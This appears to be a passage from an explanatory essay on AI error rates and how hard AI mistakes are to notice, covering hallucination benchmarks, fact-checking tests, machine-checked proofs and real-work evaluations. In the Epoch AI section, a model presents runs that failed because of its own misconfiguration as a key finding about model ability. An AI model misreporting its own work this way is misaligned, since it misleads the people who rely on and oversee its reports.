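Chakrabarti also reports that risk made up 31% of the squared disagreement in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 14-billion-parameter one. This increase follows from the mathematics and does not indicate a new fault in larger models. When two sets of probabilities are close, bias is about half of risk, so squared bias shrinks faster than risk does. A risk of 0.2 goes with a bias of about 0.1, or 0.01 when squared, while a risk of 0.02 goes with a squared bias of only about 0.0001. Risk's share of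 the disagreement therefore grows as any model comes closer to the oracle, even though both quantities shrink.

The study's best evidence that errors are becoming harder to notice concerns automatic detection. Semantic entropy, which detects errors by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run. Across four models, 10,900 false claims followed another and 2,858 came first in a run, so the detector responded less to the more common kind of error.

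The detector's signal also weakened as model size increased. Between the smallest model and the eight-billion-parameter one, average semantic entropy fell by 30% for first errors and by 37% for later ones. If it fell as much for true claims, the detector may have separated true claims from errors as well as before with a lower threshold. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so whether the leading models behave the same way remains open.

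### Wrong answers and missing answers

Tests of factual knowledge cover the newest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, tests models independently and publishes the results. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy.

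The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. Its denominator excludes right answers, so it is not the share of a model's answers that are false.

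Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67). The difference between the two means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which leaves 9% with a partial answer or none. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. Most of the model's answers were still correct: excluding partial answers and non-answers, it was right on 79 of every 91 questions.

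The same arithmetic works for earlier versions of the leaderboard. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
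| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (harder questions) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Each model had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard at the time. In well under a year, the most accurate model's share of wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, even though the questions became harder. The share of partial or missing answers was the same for the two Claude models, so the improvement between them came from more correct answers, not more abstention.

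If scores on this test followed the formula for recalling references, the rise from 57% to 79% would require about five times as many parameters. The two tests differ and the companies don't publish their models' sizes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from size. Memorised questions probably don't explain the gain, because average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the published and private questions.

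This is the clearest evidence that accuracy is catching up on questions with short, known answers. But when Fable 5.2 lacked the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more often than it declined to answer, and readers would rarely be able to spot those errors from its grammar.

Other models decline to answer far more often. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so each answers at most about 66% correctly. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, and a version of Gemini 4 that got more than about half of the questions right would beat it.

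A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is probably hundreds of times smaller than the leading models. The rate can even rise as a model improves. If a model goes from 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions to 90 right, 6 wrong and 4 abstentions, its rate rises from 50% to 60%, although it makes less than a third as many errors.

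Figures from different sources may not be comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI revised the hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra's rate is much lower than Sol's both before and after the revisions. But such low rates clearly measure something different from Artificial Analysis's, so Astra's 2% can't be compared with Fable's 57%.

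### The same question on different days

Asking a chatbot each question only once doesn't show whether its answers change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

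The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. If an answer changes between Sunday and Monday but the facts do not, the answer does not track the facts, and a person who asks only once can't tell.

The weaknesses in confidence were easy to miss. Some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. Rules in the United Kingdom often differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several models gave one answer as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer may be correct for most people who ask, but someone in Scotland who gets the English rule can't tell from the wording that it doesn't apply.

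In these errors, unlike an invented birthday, the model had learned something true but left out its limits. Search can help with outdated facts, but a page about English rules may not mention Scotland either. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles correcting those claims.

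The benchmark has 22 questions, mostly on British matters, so it can't give a general error rate, and a first report can't show a trend. The results do support the prediction that the remaining errors are hard to notice, since omitting a qualification doesn't make a sentence less fluent.

### Work that a program can check

Progress has been fastest in mathematics, where a program can check an entire argument. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker rejects any step that only sounds right, so fluency alone doesn't help a model pass the check.

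In November 2026 Anthropic posted a Lean formalization, credited to a Claude model, of a claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Mathematicians had not yet checked it, Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*. If the claim is right, some simply defined polynomials can't be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. Earlier that month, Claude Fable 5.2 produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. The first complete proof of this kind, in September, had taken a team of AI agents 11 days (Anthropic, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

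Besides catching errors, a checker makes repeated attempts useful. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a lemma on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 100 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. Without a checker, the valid proof would be mixed in with about 95 invalid ones that might read just as well.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean, so someone still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, so a person has very little to check compared with the proof itself.

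Physics calculations rarely come with a formal proof, but they often have a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with the tools a physicist would have. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

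As models improve, the answer key will more often be the one that is wrong when a model disagrees with it. Suppose that 4% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 20% of the problems wrong, and its errors are independent of those in the key, the key is wrong in about 14% of the cases where only one of the two is right. If the model gets 2% wrong, that figure rises to about 67%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade models' answers to leading physics benchmarks, and found that some of the evaluations were broken and that the best models had nearly reached the top of the scale. A person who disagrees with one of these models on such a problem therefore has reason to check their own work as well.

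A right final answer doesn't guarantee a sound derivation, and *TheoPhysEval* graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded the parts of each solution. Five models completely solved between 49% and 68% of its 63 problems that asked them to derive published results. Access to tools helped four of the models on a second set of problems, about what follows when the theoretical conditions change, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. The models and problems differed from those in *TheoPhysEval*, so the gap between 98% and 68% doesn't measure the effect of the grading method. It does suggest that accuracy is lower, or at least harder to establish, in the parts of a solution that final-answer grading doesn't check.

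### Work that needs judgement

Many professional tasks have no final answer to compare. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and plans for experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

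In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, with work that met an average of 65% of the requirements for human employees. They would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

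Fluent work can mislead even when its figures are correct. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The data were real, but the conclusion was false, and proofreading or checking the figures would not have revealed the mistake. A reader would have had to ask why the runs had failed.

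Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

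The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters because a model that writes 100 drafts needs a way to choose the best. The proof checker Lean does this for proofs. If a model judges its own drafts and favours the kind of text it writes, writing more drafts may help little. Using the same preferences as a training reward could make the problem worse.

The results also suggest rapid progress. Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. The best average score rose by 17 points in about a month, assuming Epoch kept the tasks and grading the same. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks once models master them will tend to leave a test made up of tasks they fail.

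Models can also surpass experts at some work without a definite answer. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which both an AI judge and former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research. Both preferred the AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts in a large majority of cases. The AI judge may have favoured writing like its own. The editors' verdict is harder to dismiss because they had long experience of judging reviews. Still, a preference for the more thorough review does not establish that each of its criticisms is correct.

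Models can be better at some parts of a research project than at others. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A study's design can be checked against known standards, such as whether it separates cause from coincidence, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

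An objective measure isn't always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that they had not seen. The researchers could measure exactly how much each invention improved a model, yet the best one achieved only 15% of the gain from the published method. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Lean can check a step in a proof with almost no computing time, so a model can make many failed attempts before it succeeds, but an idea that needs a long training run to test allows far fewer.
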